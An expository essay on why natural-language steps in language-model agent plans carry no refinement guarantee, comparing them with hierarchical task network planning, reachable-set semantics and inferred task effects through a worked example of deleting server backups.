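# Why natural-language steps in language-model agent plans carry no refinement guarantee

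## Plan steps, refinements and the guarantee at issue

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions as well as to write text. The actions are ones ordinary software can execute, such as running a terminal command, editing a file or clicking on a web page. Many agents handle longer tasks in two stages. The model first writes a short plan in ordinary language, which a person or another program may read and approve. Then, in a loop, the model receives a description of the current situation, picks one tool call (a request to execute one action), receives the result and picks the next call, until it treats the task as finished.

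Approval therefore applies to sentences, while the consequences come from tool calls that the agent selects later. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead to a goal, have studied a similar arrangement since the 1970s. Their systems also produce a coarse plan first and fill in the details later, and under some conditions the researchers can prove that the coarse plan has an acceptable detailed version. It is not obvious how much of such a proof still holds when the plan's steps are sentences.

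A primitive action is an operation the agent can execute directly, such as one command, edit or tool call. A high-level step is a plan entry that the agent must turn into several primitive actions to execute it. An abstract plan is an ordered set of high-level steps, and a run is one sequence of primitive actions.

### Plans in words

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) explicitly defines the two levels for web agents, which carry out tasks in a browser. It represents a plan as a list P = [g₁, g₂, …, gₙ], where each gᵢ is a subgoal that "can be grounded into a sequence of low-level executable actions". During execution, the agent repeatedly looks at the current page and chooses an action, producing a trajectory that attempts to satisfy the subgoal. The test set has 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the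 user's home store. Plans based on experts' annotations averaged 3.04 subgoals and 7.08 low-level actions, while plans that a model wrote in words averaged 5.51 and 11.94, so both kinds had a little over two actions per subgoal on average.

"Can be grounded" means that some sequence of actions goes with the subgoal, but the definition has no condition that separates a correct grounding from an incorrect one. Aghzal and colleagues do add a later check, a function that returns 1 if and only if the subgoal's effects hold in the state the agent has reached. For a subgoal in free text, however, nobody has written those effects down, and the check relies on a second call to a language model to judge whether they hold. This may catch many failures, but only after the actions have happened, which is too late for someone who had to approve the plan beforehand. The same paper contrasts plans in words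 with plans in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation in which each step has explicit preconditions and effects, and describes natural language as having no mechanism to enforce a plan's structure.

*HELP* (Korchemnyi, Onishchenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot system with the same division of labour. One language model breaks an instruction into subtasks in plain words, and a second translates each subtask into commands that the robot can execute. Moving a pillow from the floor to the couch becomes four commands: walk to the pillow, grasp it, walk to the couch and release it. The instruction "Pick up the clothes from the floor and place them in the drawer" is harder because "clothes" covers an unknown number of objects, so the system first checks its map of the room for the items there and then writes one subtask for each. The robot still makes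 some choices during execution. When a command doesn't specify an object's location, for example, the robot applies its own heuristic, such as taking the nearest instance.

In a small example, a server holds four items: two expired backups, o1 and o2; last night's backup, n; and the live database, d. The only primitive action is to delete one item, so a run is a sequence of deletions. An agent proposes a plan with the single step "Clean up the old backups", and an administrator approves it, wanting o1 and o2 deleted and n and d kept. Most readers would expect the agent to delete o1 and o2 and stop. It is less clear whether n counts as old, since it is older than the data now in the database, and nothing attached to the step specifies this.

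### Runs and refinements

Planning research began with the lower of the two levels. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, trace the field to the 1960s and the wish to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. STRIPS, the planner of the robot Shakey, gave its name to a notation that is still in use. A state is a set of facts. An action has a list of facts that must be in the state before it can take place (its preconditions), a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. Taking action a in state s produces the state (s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a). For example, deleting a backup has the precondition that the backup is present, adds nothing, and deletes the fact that the backup is present. The notation can therefore describe the agent's individual operations in the server example well, and the difficulty lies at the higher level.

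Planners gained an upper level in the mid-1970s. Sacerdoti (1974), in *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces*, presented ABSTRIPS, which modified STRIPS to solve a problem in a simplified space and then add detail level by level. Sacerdoti (1975), in *A Structure For Plans and Behavior*, described the NOAH programs, which stored knowledge about actions in a procedural net. Georgievski and Aiello (2014), in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, count NOAH as the first hierarchical task network planner. Such a planner keeps replacing compound tasks with smaller ones until only primitive tasks remain.

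A refinement is a run, or a more detailed plan, that counts as carrying out a high-level step or an abstract plan. Lascarides's lecture slides, *Planning and acting in the real world*, use the example of a trip from home to San Francisco airport. They list two refinements of the step "go to the airport". The agent can drive to the long-term car park and take the shuttle, which requires a car at home, or take a taxi, which requires cash. A refinement may contain further high-level steps, which must be refined in turn. Lascarides calls a refinement that contains only primitive actions an implementation. To implement a whole plan, the agent implements each step and joins the results end to end.

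This definition depends on what "counts as" means. In the airport example, a person has written down what counts, so a bus ride is not a refinement of the step even if it gets the traveller to the terminal. The refinement relation is the rule that decides which runs are refinements of which steps. An approver and an agent who both read "Clean up the old backups" each have some such rule in mind, perhaps the same one, but neither has a written rule to consult.

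### Two forms of guarantee

A refinement guarantee is a proved statement about the refinements of an abstract plan. It can take two forms. Let R(p) be the set of runs that are refinements of plan p, s₀ the starting state and G the set of goal states. The first form asserts that at least one refinement reaches the goal:

∃ r ∈ R(p) : result(s₀, r) ∈ G

The second asserts that all refinements share some property φ, for instance that none of them deletes the live database:

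∀ r ∈ R(p) : φ(r)

Neither form implies the other. If the rule for the backup step allowed any sequence of deletions, the first form would hold, since deleting o1 and then o2 is one such sequence, but some permitted runs would destroy the database. If the rule allowed only the run that deletes o1 and stops, every refinement would spare the database, but none would reach the administrator's goal. Both forms also presuppose R(p). Without a refinement relation, "some" and "every" have no definite set of runs to range over, so the statements are incomplete rather than false.

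Which form a person needs depends on who chooses the implementation. Lascarides uses the first form as the test of a good plan: a high-level plan achieves the goal if at least one implementation does, even if others fail, because the agent decides which one to execute. This is reasonable for a planner that can work out the consequences of each option and wants to reach the goal. It offers less to someone who approves the plan but does not choose the implementation. *Theory for Coordinating Concurrent Hierarchical Planning Agents Using Summary Information* addresses a version of this problem in which several agents execute hierarchical plans at once. Clement and Durfee summarise, at the abstract level, which preconditions and effects must apply when a plan is refined and which only may.

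Even the first form is harder to obtain than one might expect. In ABSTRIPS-style planning, the abstract level drops some preconditions, and refinement keeps the abstract actions and inserts others to satisfy those preconditions. Aiello and Georgievski's notes give the example of a locked house. With the requirement to hold the key dropped, "unlock the door, leave" is an abstract solution, and refinement adds "get the keys" at the front. If the keys are lost and the only way out is a back door, this abstract plan has no refinement that uses that exit. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) names the condition that excludes such dead ends: whenever a concrete solution exists, every abstract solution can be refined into one without returning to the abstract level for a different plan.

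*Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, by Bacchus and Yang, calls the downward refinement property "a strong requirement that is not often met in practice". Bacchus and Yang therefore used a probability p that a solution at one level has a refinement at the next, with the property holding when p = 1. They were studying search efficiency, but p also distinguishes a guarantee from a good record. Planning in words may well help an agent succeed, and its plans may usually turn out to be workable. That would be evidence that p is high for those tasks, but it would not prove that the next plan can be refined.

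### Evaluators who see the plan and not the run

The second form of guarantee matters most where one party evaluates plans and another carries them out. Eric Drexler proposed such a separation as a general approach to AI safety. His "open agency" model replaces the single opaque agent that both plans and acts with separate roles. Generative models produce a range of proposals in response to a prompt, and other systems criticise and compare these to help people choose. Task-oriented agents then implement the chosen proposal in increments, under schedules and budgets. Very capable models could fill any or all of these roles, so the scheme does not depend on keeping the implementing agents weak.

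Part of the attraction of an open agency is that its plans are visible, because they have to pass from one component to another, whereas a unitary agent's plan may be internal and unreadable. Drexler argues in a footnote that downstream components must be able to interpret a plan description as actions, that humans may be able to interpret it too "with caveats", and that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. This seems right, but a description that the evaluator and implementer can both interpret may still mean different things to them. The administrator takes "Clean up the old backups" to exclude n, but an implementing agent could understand the sentence without difficulty and delete n as well. The server would then undergo a run outside the set that the evaluator judged.

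Drexler's model includes two safeguards separate from the evaluation of plans. Execution is independently monitored, and small steps leave time to revise. These safeguards can work even if the plan's wording determines very little about the run. How much evaluating the plan contributes by itself remains open, and depends on whether a property that the evaluator finds in the plan must also hold of the run.

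### Three things that can support a guarantee

Formal planning has three ways of tying a high-level step to its runs. One is an effect description, a formal statement of when the step can be taken and which states it can lead to. It extends the STRIPS treatment of primitive actions to high-level steps, which may lead to several different states because they can have several refinements. Planners call the set of these states the step's reachable set. For the backup step, a useful effect description would have to mention n and d as well as the items that are meant to go.

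Decomposition methods are another. A method is a stored rule that gives one permitted way to replace a high-level step with smaller steps, such as either of the two routes to the airport. Georgievski and Aiello define it as a compound task paired with the network of tasks that may replace it. They define a solution as a sequence of primitive operations that can be executed from the initial state and results from decomposing the initial task network. Methods limit what the planner may do, but only as well as they are written. The planner SHOP was disqualified from the International Planning Competition in 2000 because the knowledge supplied to it was badly written and it produced plans that did not solve the competition's problems.

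The remaining option is to define the refinement relation itself and check that it holds. *Characterizing abstraction hierarchies for planning* (Knoblock, Tenenberg and Yang, 1991) gave an early formal definition for solutions at different levels of an ABSTRIPS-style hierarchy. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) gives a more general treatment. It starts with a coarse and a detailed description of the same agent, both complete, and a mapping from each high-level action to a program over the detailed actions. In the paper's delivery example, "deliver the shipment" maps to unloading it and then getting a signature, and the high-level fact "delivered" translates as "unloaded and signed". No refinement of the step can therefore end without a signature, which is a guarantee of the second form. If the coarse description is what the paper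 calls a sound abstraction of the detailed one, the first form also holds for whole plans. Whenever the coarse description implies that a sequence of steps can be executed and achieves some condition, the detailed one implies that some refinement of the sequence can be executed and achieves the translated condition. The paper also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for verifying sound abstraction, but someone has to write both descriptions and the mapping before they can be checked.

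## What a step says about the state it leads to

A planner can predict the result of a primitive action from its STRIPS lists. In the earlier server example, the starting state is {o1, o2, n, d}, where each symbol means that the item is present. Deleting o1 produces {o2, n, d}.

Neither n nor d appears in the description of this deletion, but both are certain to be present afterwards, because the update rule keeps every fact that is in neither list. A frame condition is the part of an effect description that covers what a step leaves unchanged, and in STRIPS the update rule supplies it. A high-level step has no such rule. Its result depends on which primitive actions the planner or agent later selects, so whoever writes its description has to work out what might change as well as what should change.

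### Reachable sets

Marthi, Russell and Wolfe (2007), in *Angelic Semantics for High-Level Actions*, described a high-level step by its reachable set. For a step h and a starting state s, this set contains the result of every refinement of h that the agent could execute from s:

Reach(s, h) = { result(s, r) : r is a refinement of h that can be executed in s }

Suppose someone has written down two permitted ways of carrying out "Clean up the old backups": delete o1 and o2, or delete o1, o2 and n. From the starting state, the reachable set is then { {n, d}, {d} }. For a plan with two steps, the planner takes each state that h₁ can reach, works out what h₂ can reach from there, and pools the results:

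Reach(s, [h₁, h₂]) = ⋃ Reach(s′, h₂), over all s′ in Reach(s, h₁)

The plan counts as a solution if the final reachable set contains at least one goal state. The semantics is called "angelic" because it assumes that whoever makes the open choices will make them in the planning agent's interest. The administrator's goal state {n, d} is in the reachable set, so the one-step plan is a solution, even though one of the two permitted ways to carry it out destroys last night's backup.

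Exact reachable sets are hard to compute, so Marthi and colleagues let the planner use upper and lower approximations. An upper approximation contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. A lower approximation contains only reachable states, though it may miss some. If the upper approximation contains no goal state, the planner can discard the plan without refining it, since no refinement could succeed. If the lower approximation contains a goal state, the planner can commit to the plan. Otherwise, it has to replace one of the steps with each of its possible refinements and test each resulting plan.

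For the backup step, let the upper approximation be the four states in which o1 is gone and d is present, and the lower approximation the single state {n, d}. If the goal is an empty server, the planner rejects the step immediately, because d is present in all four upper states. If the goal is {n, d}, it accepts the step. If the goal is {d}, with last night's backup gone too, that state is only in the upper approximation, so the planner has to refine the step to determine that the longer way works. The state {o2, n, d} is also only in the upper approximation, but refining the step to reach it fails.

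Committing early saves much search. Once the planner has found a goal state in the lower approximation of a long plan, it works backwards. It picks a state from which the last step can reach the goal, then a state from which the step before can reach that one, and so on until every step has a start and a target. It can then refine the steps as separate small problems, all of them solvable because lower approximations contain only reachable states. Marthi and colleagues show that solutions defined this way automatically have the downward refinement property, which Bacchus and Yang had found to be uncommon in practice.

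All of this depends on the sets being correct. If the lower approximation includes a state that no refinement reaches, the planner commits to a plan that nobody can carry out. Errors in the upper approximation are worse for an approver who doesn't choose the refinement. If d is present in every state in the upper approximation, the approver can conclude that no refinement ends with the live database gone, but that conclusion is false if the set omits a reachable state where d is absent.

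### A description for the backup step

The simplest effect description that the administrator could ask for has two lines:

- Precondition: o1 and o2 are present.
- Effect: o1 and o2 are absent.

Four states satisfy this effect, namely {n, d}, {n}, {d} and the empty state. A run that wipes the server therefore meets the description just as well as the run the administrator has in mind. One more line changes that:

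- Frame condition: every other item that was present is still present.

The new description leaves only {n, d}. The longer of the two permitted ways deletes n, which conflicts with that description, so somebody has to withdraw that way or weaken the description. Either change would settle, before the agent deletes anything, whether it may delete last night's backup.

Most English speakers would read the frame condition into the approved sentence. Someone who asks for the old backups to go doesn't expect to lose the database, and a language model will usually interpret the request the same way. Stating the condition explicitly, as in "Clean up the old backups and leave everything else alone", protects d but not n. Nobody has specified which backups count as old, so "everything else" may or may not include n. The formal frame condition works because the effect line lists o1 and o2 by name.

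The condition also works because the model of the server is tiny, and "every other item" covers only two things. On a real server, deleting a file changes the free disk space and probably adds a line to a log, so a literal "nothing else changes" would be false in every run. A usable frame condition must specify which facts persist, and it covers only facts that its author thought to represent. It also restricts only the end state, not how the agent reaches it, which decomposition methods specify.

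### Compound tasks that are only names

The comparison so far overstates how much formal planning specifies. In the most common version of hierarchical task network planning, the high-level steps, called compound tasks, have no preconditions or effects either. This is true of HDDL, the description language of the International Planning Competition in 2020 and 2023 (Olz, Lodemann and colleagues, *An Extensive Empirical Evaluation of Inferring Preconditions and Effects of Compound Tasks*, 2025). Bercher, Höller and colleagues write in *More than a Name?* (2016) that compound tasks in the standard formalism "are just names". If researchers can prove things about plans built from such tasks, the missing effect description can't by itself be what sets "Clean up the old backups" apart from them.

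One response is to add the descriptions and require that they fit the methods. Bercher and colleagues survey the rules that planning researchers have proposed for this, which they call legality criteria. In their example, a compound task moves an object from one place to another. Its declared precondition is that the object is at the old place, and its declared effects are that the object is at the new place and no longer at the old one. The method replaces the task with two primitive actions, pick and place. Pick requires the object to be at the old place and removes it from there, and place puts it at the new one. Every item in the declaration therefore corresponds to a precondition or effect of a primitive action.

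The weakest criterion in the survey requires little more than this correspondence. For each declared precondition, some action in the method's plan must need that fact without another action in the plan supplying it. For each declared effect, some action in the plan must have that effect. The criterion catches obvious modelling mistakes, such as a declared effect that nothing in the method brings about. But a method that deleted o1, o2 and d would pass if its declared effects were the absence of o1 and o2, because the criterion doesn't require every effect of the plan to be declared. It also doesn't require a declared effect to last until the end of the plan. Bercher and colleagues observe that it leaves unclear whether the method does what its author intended, and they go on to stricter criteria.

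A declaration can satisfy even the stricter criteria and still be incomplete. The pick action also needs the robot's hand to be open. The declaration for the move task doesn't include this requirement, yet Bercher and colleagues count the example as satisfying every criterion they discuss. Declared effects don't make planning easier in general either, because under any of these criteria it remains undecidable whether a problem in this formalism has a solution.

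### Effects computed from the methods

The better answer to the objection is that a compound task has effects whether or not anyone declares them. *Revealing Hidden Preconditions and Effects of Compound HTN Planning Tasks* (Olz, Biundo and Bercher, 2021) describes these effects as hidden in the decomposition structure and gives procedures for extracting them. In the paper's example, the task of getting a truck to location C, get-to(C), has four methods: drive there from A, drive there from B, get to A first and then drive, or get to B first and then drive. The model declares no effect for get-to(C), but every way of completing it ends with the truck at C, so being at C is a guaranteed effect.

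The definitions use the same reachable sets as before. Let E(c) be the set of states in which at least one refinement of task c can be executed. A fact is a guaranteed positive effect if it holds in every state that c can reach from any state in E(c), leaving out facts that already hold throughout E(c):

eff⁺(c) = ( ⋂ Reach(s, c), over all s in E(c) ) \ ⋂ E(c)

The intersection of a set of states contains the facts that all of them share. A fact is a possible positive effect if it can be false before the task and true after some refinement, and a possible negative effect if it can be true before and false after. The backup step can be carried out in two permitted ways. Its guaranteed negative effects are o1 and o2, and its possible negative effects are o1, o2 and n. The database d is on neither list. Any fact that is neither a possible positive effect nor a possible negative effect has the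 same value before and after every refinement, so the procedure derives a frame condition automatically.

The results may not make sense if the model allows impossible states. Leaving A is only a possible effect of get-to(C), because the definition covers every state in which the task can be executed, including one where the truck is at A and B at once. A truck that starts in this state and drives from B to C is still at A. Olz and colleagues suggest that one could exclude such states by specifying which facts can't hold together.

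Computing effects exactly is computationally hard. To check whether a fact is guaranteed, the procedure uses a planner to search for a refinement that ends with the fact false. The fact is guaranteed if no such refinement exists. Each check is therefore as hard as solving a planning problem, which is PSPACE-complete for models without recursion and EXPTIME-complete in general. The 2021 paper also gives a relaxed version that runs in polynomial time. It ignores the preconditions of primitive actions and, for each fact, looks only at the last action in a refinement that adds or deletes it. Because this allows some runs that could never be executed, the relaxed list of possible effects includes every possible effect but may also include impossible ones. After a small correction for facts that are also preconditions, every effect on the relaxed list of guaranteed effects is indeed guaranteed,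 though the list may omit some.

Olz and colleagues (2025) tested both versions on 26 domains from the planning competitions, mostly using the first problem of each. They allowed each check 30 minutes per planner, tried up to two more planners if the first failed, and stopped work on a problem after 15 days. Nine domains still lacked complete results, and a tenth lacked them for its compound tasks. They attributed much of the difficulty to checks with no solution, because most planners are built to find plans and may run forever without proving that none exists, which is the proof a guarantee needs.

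Where exact answers were available, the relaxed version did well on preconditions and deletions, the results that matter to an approver. For compound tasks, it found all the preconditions and all the guaranteed deletions. It listed 4,083 possible deletions where the exact count was 4,040, so 43 were false alarms and, by the proof, it missed none. It was less accurate about additions, listing 2,784 possible ones where the exact count was 2,182 and finding only about 64 per cent of the guaranteed ones. Most possible effects were not guaranteed. In the bartending domain, an average task was certain to delete about one fact and could delete about thirteen. A fixed set of methods may therefore leave many of a task's effects uncertain, but anyone can compute how many.

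The effects these procedures infer could help to fill a gap in the work on reachable sets. Olz and Bercher (2023), in *Can They Come Together?*, point out that Marthi and colleagues do not say how to construct or verify their sets, and the 2025 evaluation repeats the criticism. The 2007 proofs assume correct descriptions, which a human modeller has to supply in most formalisms that use them. But a list of possible effects isn't yet a reachable set. If a task can delete o1 or o2 but never both, the list still contains both deletions. Olz and Bercher show that deciding whether an arbitrary group of facts can result from one refinement is NP-complete, even when the procedure ignores preconditions. For groups of a fixed size, it takes polynomial time.

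These procedures can't be applied to a worded step, because they take methods as input and a worded step has none. If every sequence of tool calls the agent could make counted as a refinement of "Clean up the old backups", everything on the server would be a possible deletion, and nothing would be guaranteed, since the agent could also choose to do nothing. The result would be the same for "Leave the server alone", so it would reflect the agent's permissions and not the plan.

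This difference is easy to miss because both kinds of step look meaningful on the page. Drew McDermott warned AI researchers about such names in 1976, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He argued that a programmer who calls a routine UNDERSTAND is liable to mislead himself and others about what it does, and would do better to call it G0034 and see whether anyone still believes that it understands. The planner's task get-to(C) can be renamed G0034 without harm, because its name is only a label for human readers. It keeps the same methods, and the procedure still finds that the truck ends up at C. A language model often acts well on a step like "Clean up the old backups", but those words are the whole specification, so if someone renames the step G0034, the agent has nothing left to act on.

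In *Towards Improving the Comprehension of HTN Planning Domains*, Olz, Wierzba and colleagues tested whether people understand tasks better when they can see the effects as well as the name. They recruited 200 people with programming skills and gave them a short tutorial on hierarchical planning. Participants then saw tasks that make a robot arm draw the letters L and U on a grid of nine positions, and had to tick the positions the arm would have visited by the end. Half of them saw the compound tasks with their inferred preconditions and effects, and the other half saw only the names. Both groups also had the decomposition and a description of the arm's basic movement.

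The group that saw the effects made a median of 6 mistakes, compared with 8 in the other group (p = .03 on a one-sided test). The difference wasn't significant on any of the three tasks taken separately, and about two thirds of participants reported trouble understanding or completing the exercise. The group that saw the effects still made many mistakes, even though the displayed effects contained the answers to at least the questions about the letter L. The paper acknowledges that the participants were mostly new to planning and that the tutorial may have been too short. Still, an effect description that a machine can use may help only a little when a person has to approve a plan by reading it.

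### Descriptions written by language models

When a natural-language step has no written effects, a language model could write them. *LODGE* (Kienle, Arenz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses this approach for household, logistics and robot assembly tasks. Given an instruction in ordinary language, the model writes a small set of high-level actions with preconditions and effects, and then a plan that uses them. The system breaks each action down, level by level, until it reaches skills that the robot already has. It runs those skills in a simulator and compares the observed effects with the predicted ones. When they differ, the system calls the model again to determine whether the fault lies in the description, the plan or the choice of skill, and then repairs it, up to 20 times per task.

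The cases most relevant to worded plans are those where the levels disagree. In one example, the model describes picking up an object with the single effect that the robot is holding it. The lower-level actions achieve this but also leave the gripper closed and a drawer open. If the next high-level action requires an open gripper, the plan looks valid at the upper level but fails when the robot tries to execute it. Kienle and colleagues call an unpredicted change to one of the action's own parameters an overshoot, and an unpredicted change to anything else a side effect. Both are failures of the frame condition, because something changes in addition to the declared effects. When the system detects one, it asks the model to correct the upper-level description. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of the two models tested, handled overshoots well but struggled with side effects, where the correction has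 to add an object missing from the original description.

Kienle and colleagues counted the errors in the finished descriptions and compared the counts with those for an earlier method by Guan and colleagues, which also has a language model write the planning model. The comparison left out the human corrections that Guan and colleagues designed their method to receive. The table gives the average number of errors per task.

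| Domain | Language model | Method | Missing definitions | Precondition errors | Effect errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | GPT-4o-mini | Guan | 3.7 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Logistics | GPT-4o-mini | LODGE | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Logistics | GPT-4.1-mini | Guan | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Logistics | GPT-4.1-mini | LODGE | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Household | GPT-4o-mini | Guan | 6.7 | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| Household | GPT-4o-mini | LODGE | 6.1 | 1.7 | 0 |
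| Household | GPT-4.1-mini | Guan | 3.8 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| Household | GPT-4.1-mini | LODGE | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Without feedback from the world, the models wrote descriptions with several mistakes per task, and even small mistakes could make a task unsolvable. None of the 45 planning tasks could be solved with the uncorrected descriptions from Guan and colleagues' method. A common reason was that the model had created two separate facts for one property, such as an appliance being on and its being off, and then wrote actions that updated only one of them. This comparison used small, older models, so current ones probably make fewer such errors.

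Simulation removed nearly all the wrong effects, but accurate effects weren't enough for a working plan. With GPT-4.1-mini, LODGE solved 20 of 21 logistics tasks and 13 of 24 household tasks. A plain language-model planner with the same simulator but no effect descriptions solved 17 and 13. Planning without a simulator solved 1 and 3, so much of the improvement seems to come from being able to try actions in the simulator. LODGE adds an explicit model that later tasks can reuse and people can inspect.

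The simulator can test only facts for which the designers supplied a detector. When the model introduces a new fact, the system assumes the definition is correct unless the model itself detects a problem. Each test also covers only one sequence of skills from one starting state, so it can show that this run had the predicted effects, but not that every refinement would. A claim about every refinement would need a fixed set of refinements, which the inference procedures have.

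For the backup step, a model-written description could still be useful. If the agent had to list the items it expected to delete before deleting anything, and the list included n, the administrator would see the misunderstanding in time to correct it. But if the list contained only o1 and o2, the agent could delete n anyway unless something compared its actions with the list, as a machine-checked contract would.

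## Which action sequences may carry out a step

An effect description limits the states a step may end in and leaves the route open. In hierarchical task network planning, decomposition methods limit the route. The method set M contains a pair (c, ω) for each method, where ω is a network of tasks that may replace the compound task c. A derivation is a chain that starts with the initial network ω₀ and ends with a network of primitive tasks:

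ω₀ → ω₁ → … → ωₖ

Each arrow represents one replacement that a pair in M permits. A solution must be executable and have such a derivation. Ordinary planning doesn't require a derivation, so any executable sequence that reaches the goal counts as a solution.

In *UMCP*, Erol, Hendler and Nau gave this kind of planning a formal semantics and proved that an algorithm for it is sound (every plan it returns is a solution) and complete (it finds a solution whenever one exists).

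### Two methods for the backup step

Let the two permitted ways of carrying out "Clean up the old backups" be the whole method set for that task:

- Method A: delete o1, then o2.
- Method B: delete o1, then o2, then n.

With four items on the server, there are 65 possible sequences of deletions, including the one that deletes nothing. The two-line effect description, in which o1 and o2 are present before and absent after, fits 38 of them. Adding the frame condition leaves two, which delete only o1 and o2, in either order. The methods also allow two sequences, but only "delete o1, then o2" satisfies both the methods and the full effect description.

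A run that deletes o2 and then o1 ends in {n, d}, as method A does, but it isn't a solution because no method produces it. A modeller who doesn't care about the order can write a method that leaves it open. Excluding other runs matters more. Suppose the server has a second primitive action, which restores the database from last night's backup. An agent could then delete o1, o2 and d, and restore d from n. Neither method allows this run. It ends in {n, d} and satisfies the effect description, including the frame condition, but the database is missing for a while and the restored copy lacks today's changes.

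The methods therefore limit what a step can mean even if nobody has stated its effects, which is why Olz and colleagues could compute effects from them. An auditor can check whether a finished run meets the derivation condition by looking for a chain of replacements that produces it. Bercher and colleagues prove that this check is at most NP-complete in their formalism, so it may be slow on large problems but always finishes.

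A closed list can contain bad methods, such as method B, and it can also omit necessary ones. If no method applies to a task in the current state, the planner returns no plan, even when a person would see an obvious way to proceed.

### Decompositions made up on arrival

A language-model agent rarely gets stuck for lack of a method, because it doesn't use a method set. When it reaches the step "Clean up the old backups", it works out a way to do so from the wording, its training and what it can see on the server. It may work out a different way next time.

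AdaPlan-H, which Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, present, is a recent example that looks much like hierarchical planning. A language model writes a coarse plan from the task instruction, then a more detailed version of the same plan, up to three levels, with fewer levels for simpler tasks. In a task about mixing green paint, a step for finding blue and yellow paint becomes separate steps for finding the cupboard and identifying the paints. Another model, the actor, receives all the levels and chooses each action from a probability distribution:

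aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | u, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ, p)

Here u is the instruction, the a's and o's are the actions and observations so far, and p is the plan. The plan is one of the inputs to the probabilities. It can make suitable actions much more likely, but nothing in the formula excludes an action that the plan doesn't provide for.

The most detailed level doesn't reach primitive actions either. Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the training plans, and told it that this level "is still a plan, not executable actions" and that each step should focus on what to do, not exactly how. For each task they obtained five three-level plans and cut each one off at every level, which gave 15 candidates. A small actor model, Llama-3.1-8B, attempted the task several times with each candidate. Tan and colleagues kept the plan with the highest average reward, preferring fewer levels.

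AdaPlan-H's reward depends on the outcome, so a plan gets the same credit whichever route the actor took. This is a sensible way to find helpful plans. On unfamiliar household tasks, the same actor succeeded 59 per cent of the time with AdaPlan-H and 19 per cent without an explicit plan, and GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 40 to 83 per cent. The results depended on the actor. Choosing Qwen2.5-7B's training plans by its own results instead of Llama's raised its score on unfamiliar science tasks from 0.44 to 0.52 but lowered it on household tasks from 0.89 to 0.77.

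### Counting the variation

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much an agent's behaviour varies on the same task. Six models each made ten attempts at 19 tasks, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting. The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the model. Three models averaged 1.6 distinct tool sequences per task over ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 2.2 and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 3.3. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60 per cent of the time. Yagubyan also cites an earlier study by Mehta and colleagues, which found 2.0 to 4.2 distinct sequences in ten runs for agents that answered questions using only search.

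These agents, built on models from 2024 and 2025, were fairly consistent, and newer ones may be more so. However, Yagubyan's sequences contain only tool names. On the server, a run that deletes o1 and o2 and a run that deletes n and d would count as the same sequence, "delete, delete". The arguments passed to the tools varied more than the sequences, averaging 0.69 compared with 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical, although the argument score also falls when two runs call different tools.

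Yagubyan considers variation in arguments benign because it didn't predict failure, while variation in the tool sequence did. This is plausible for the tasks tested, where much of the argument variation came from search phrases, date formats and message wording. The conclusion wouldn't carry over to the backup step, where the argument alone determines whether the agent deletes an expired backup or the live database.

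*GraphACM* (2026) compares runs more finely by merging their equivalent states into single nodes of a graph, with actions as labelled edges. A node with several outgoing edges marks a state from which the agent has acted differently. The graph somewhat resembles a method set, but it contains only what the agent has done in the runs so far. If an agent deletes n in one run out of fifty, ten test runs have about an 82 per cent chance of missing the deletion. Repeating a task on a live system is also awkward. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) points out that earlier runs may modify a shared database, so that later runs no longer repeat the same experiment.

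### Planners that use a language model for one part

Some researchers keep the hierarchical planner and use a language model to supply something the planner needs. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on what the model supplies.

*Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues, 2026) leaves the methods unchanged. Its language models write a heuristic, a short program that estimates how many primitive actions remain before the planner completes its tasks. The planner uses this estimate to choose which option to explore next, but never discards an option because of a bad estimate. Every plan it returns still comes from the original methods, so soundness is unaffected.

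The models can therefore make many mistakes without producing a wrong plan. Nine models wrote 928 candidate heuristics, of which 365 failed an import check. Another 81 passed the check but solved no problems, most often because their code handled the planner's state format incorrectly. A heuristic that runs but estimates badly slows the search and may prevent it from finding a plan within the limit of 30 minutes per problem. With one model and one search algorithm chosen in advance for each domain, the generated heuristics solved 143 of 180 problems, compared with 132 and 130 for two standard heuristics in the same planner. The 143 slightly overstates their performance because it counts a problem as solved if any of the chosen model's candidates solved it.

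Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025), in *ChatHTN*, let the model supply missing decompositions. In their example, a package has to travel by truck, then by plane, then by truck again, and the planner has no method for the flight. A standard planner would give up at this point. ChatHTN keeps a current state, a list of remaining tasks and the plan so far, and deals with the next task as follows:

1. If the task is primitive, the planner checks its preconditions in the current state. If they hold, it updates the state and adds the action to the plan. Otherwise, it abandons this branch of the search.
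2. If the task is compound, the planner tries each applicable stored method and puts the method's subtasks at the front of the list.
3. If no stored method leads to a plan, the planner sends ChatGPT the task with its declared preconditions and effects, the current state and the available primitive actions, and requests a breakdown. A second request has ChatGPT convert its answer into a sequence of those primitive actions, which go to the front of the list.

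The planner inserts a verifier task after every decomposition, whether stored or generated. The verifier is a primitive task that changes nothing and has the compound task's declared effects as its preconditions. For the flight, the declared effect is that the package is at the destination airport. If ChatGPT's sequence leaves the package on the plane, the planner can't apply the verifier and abandons the branch.

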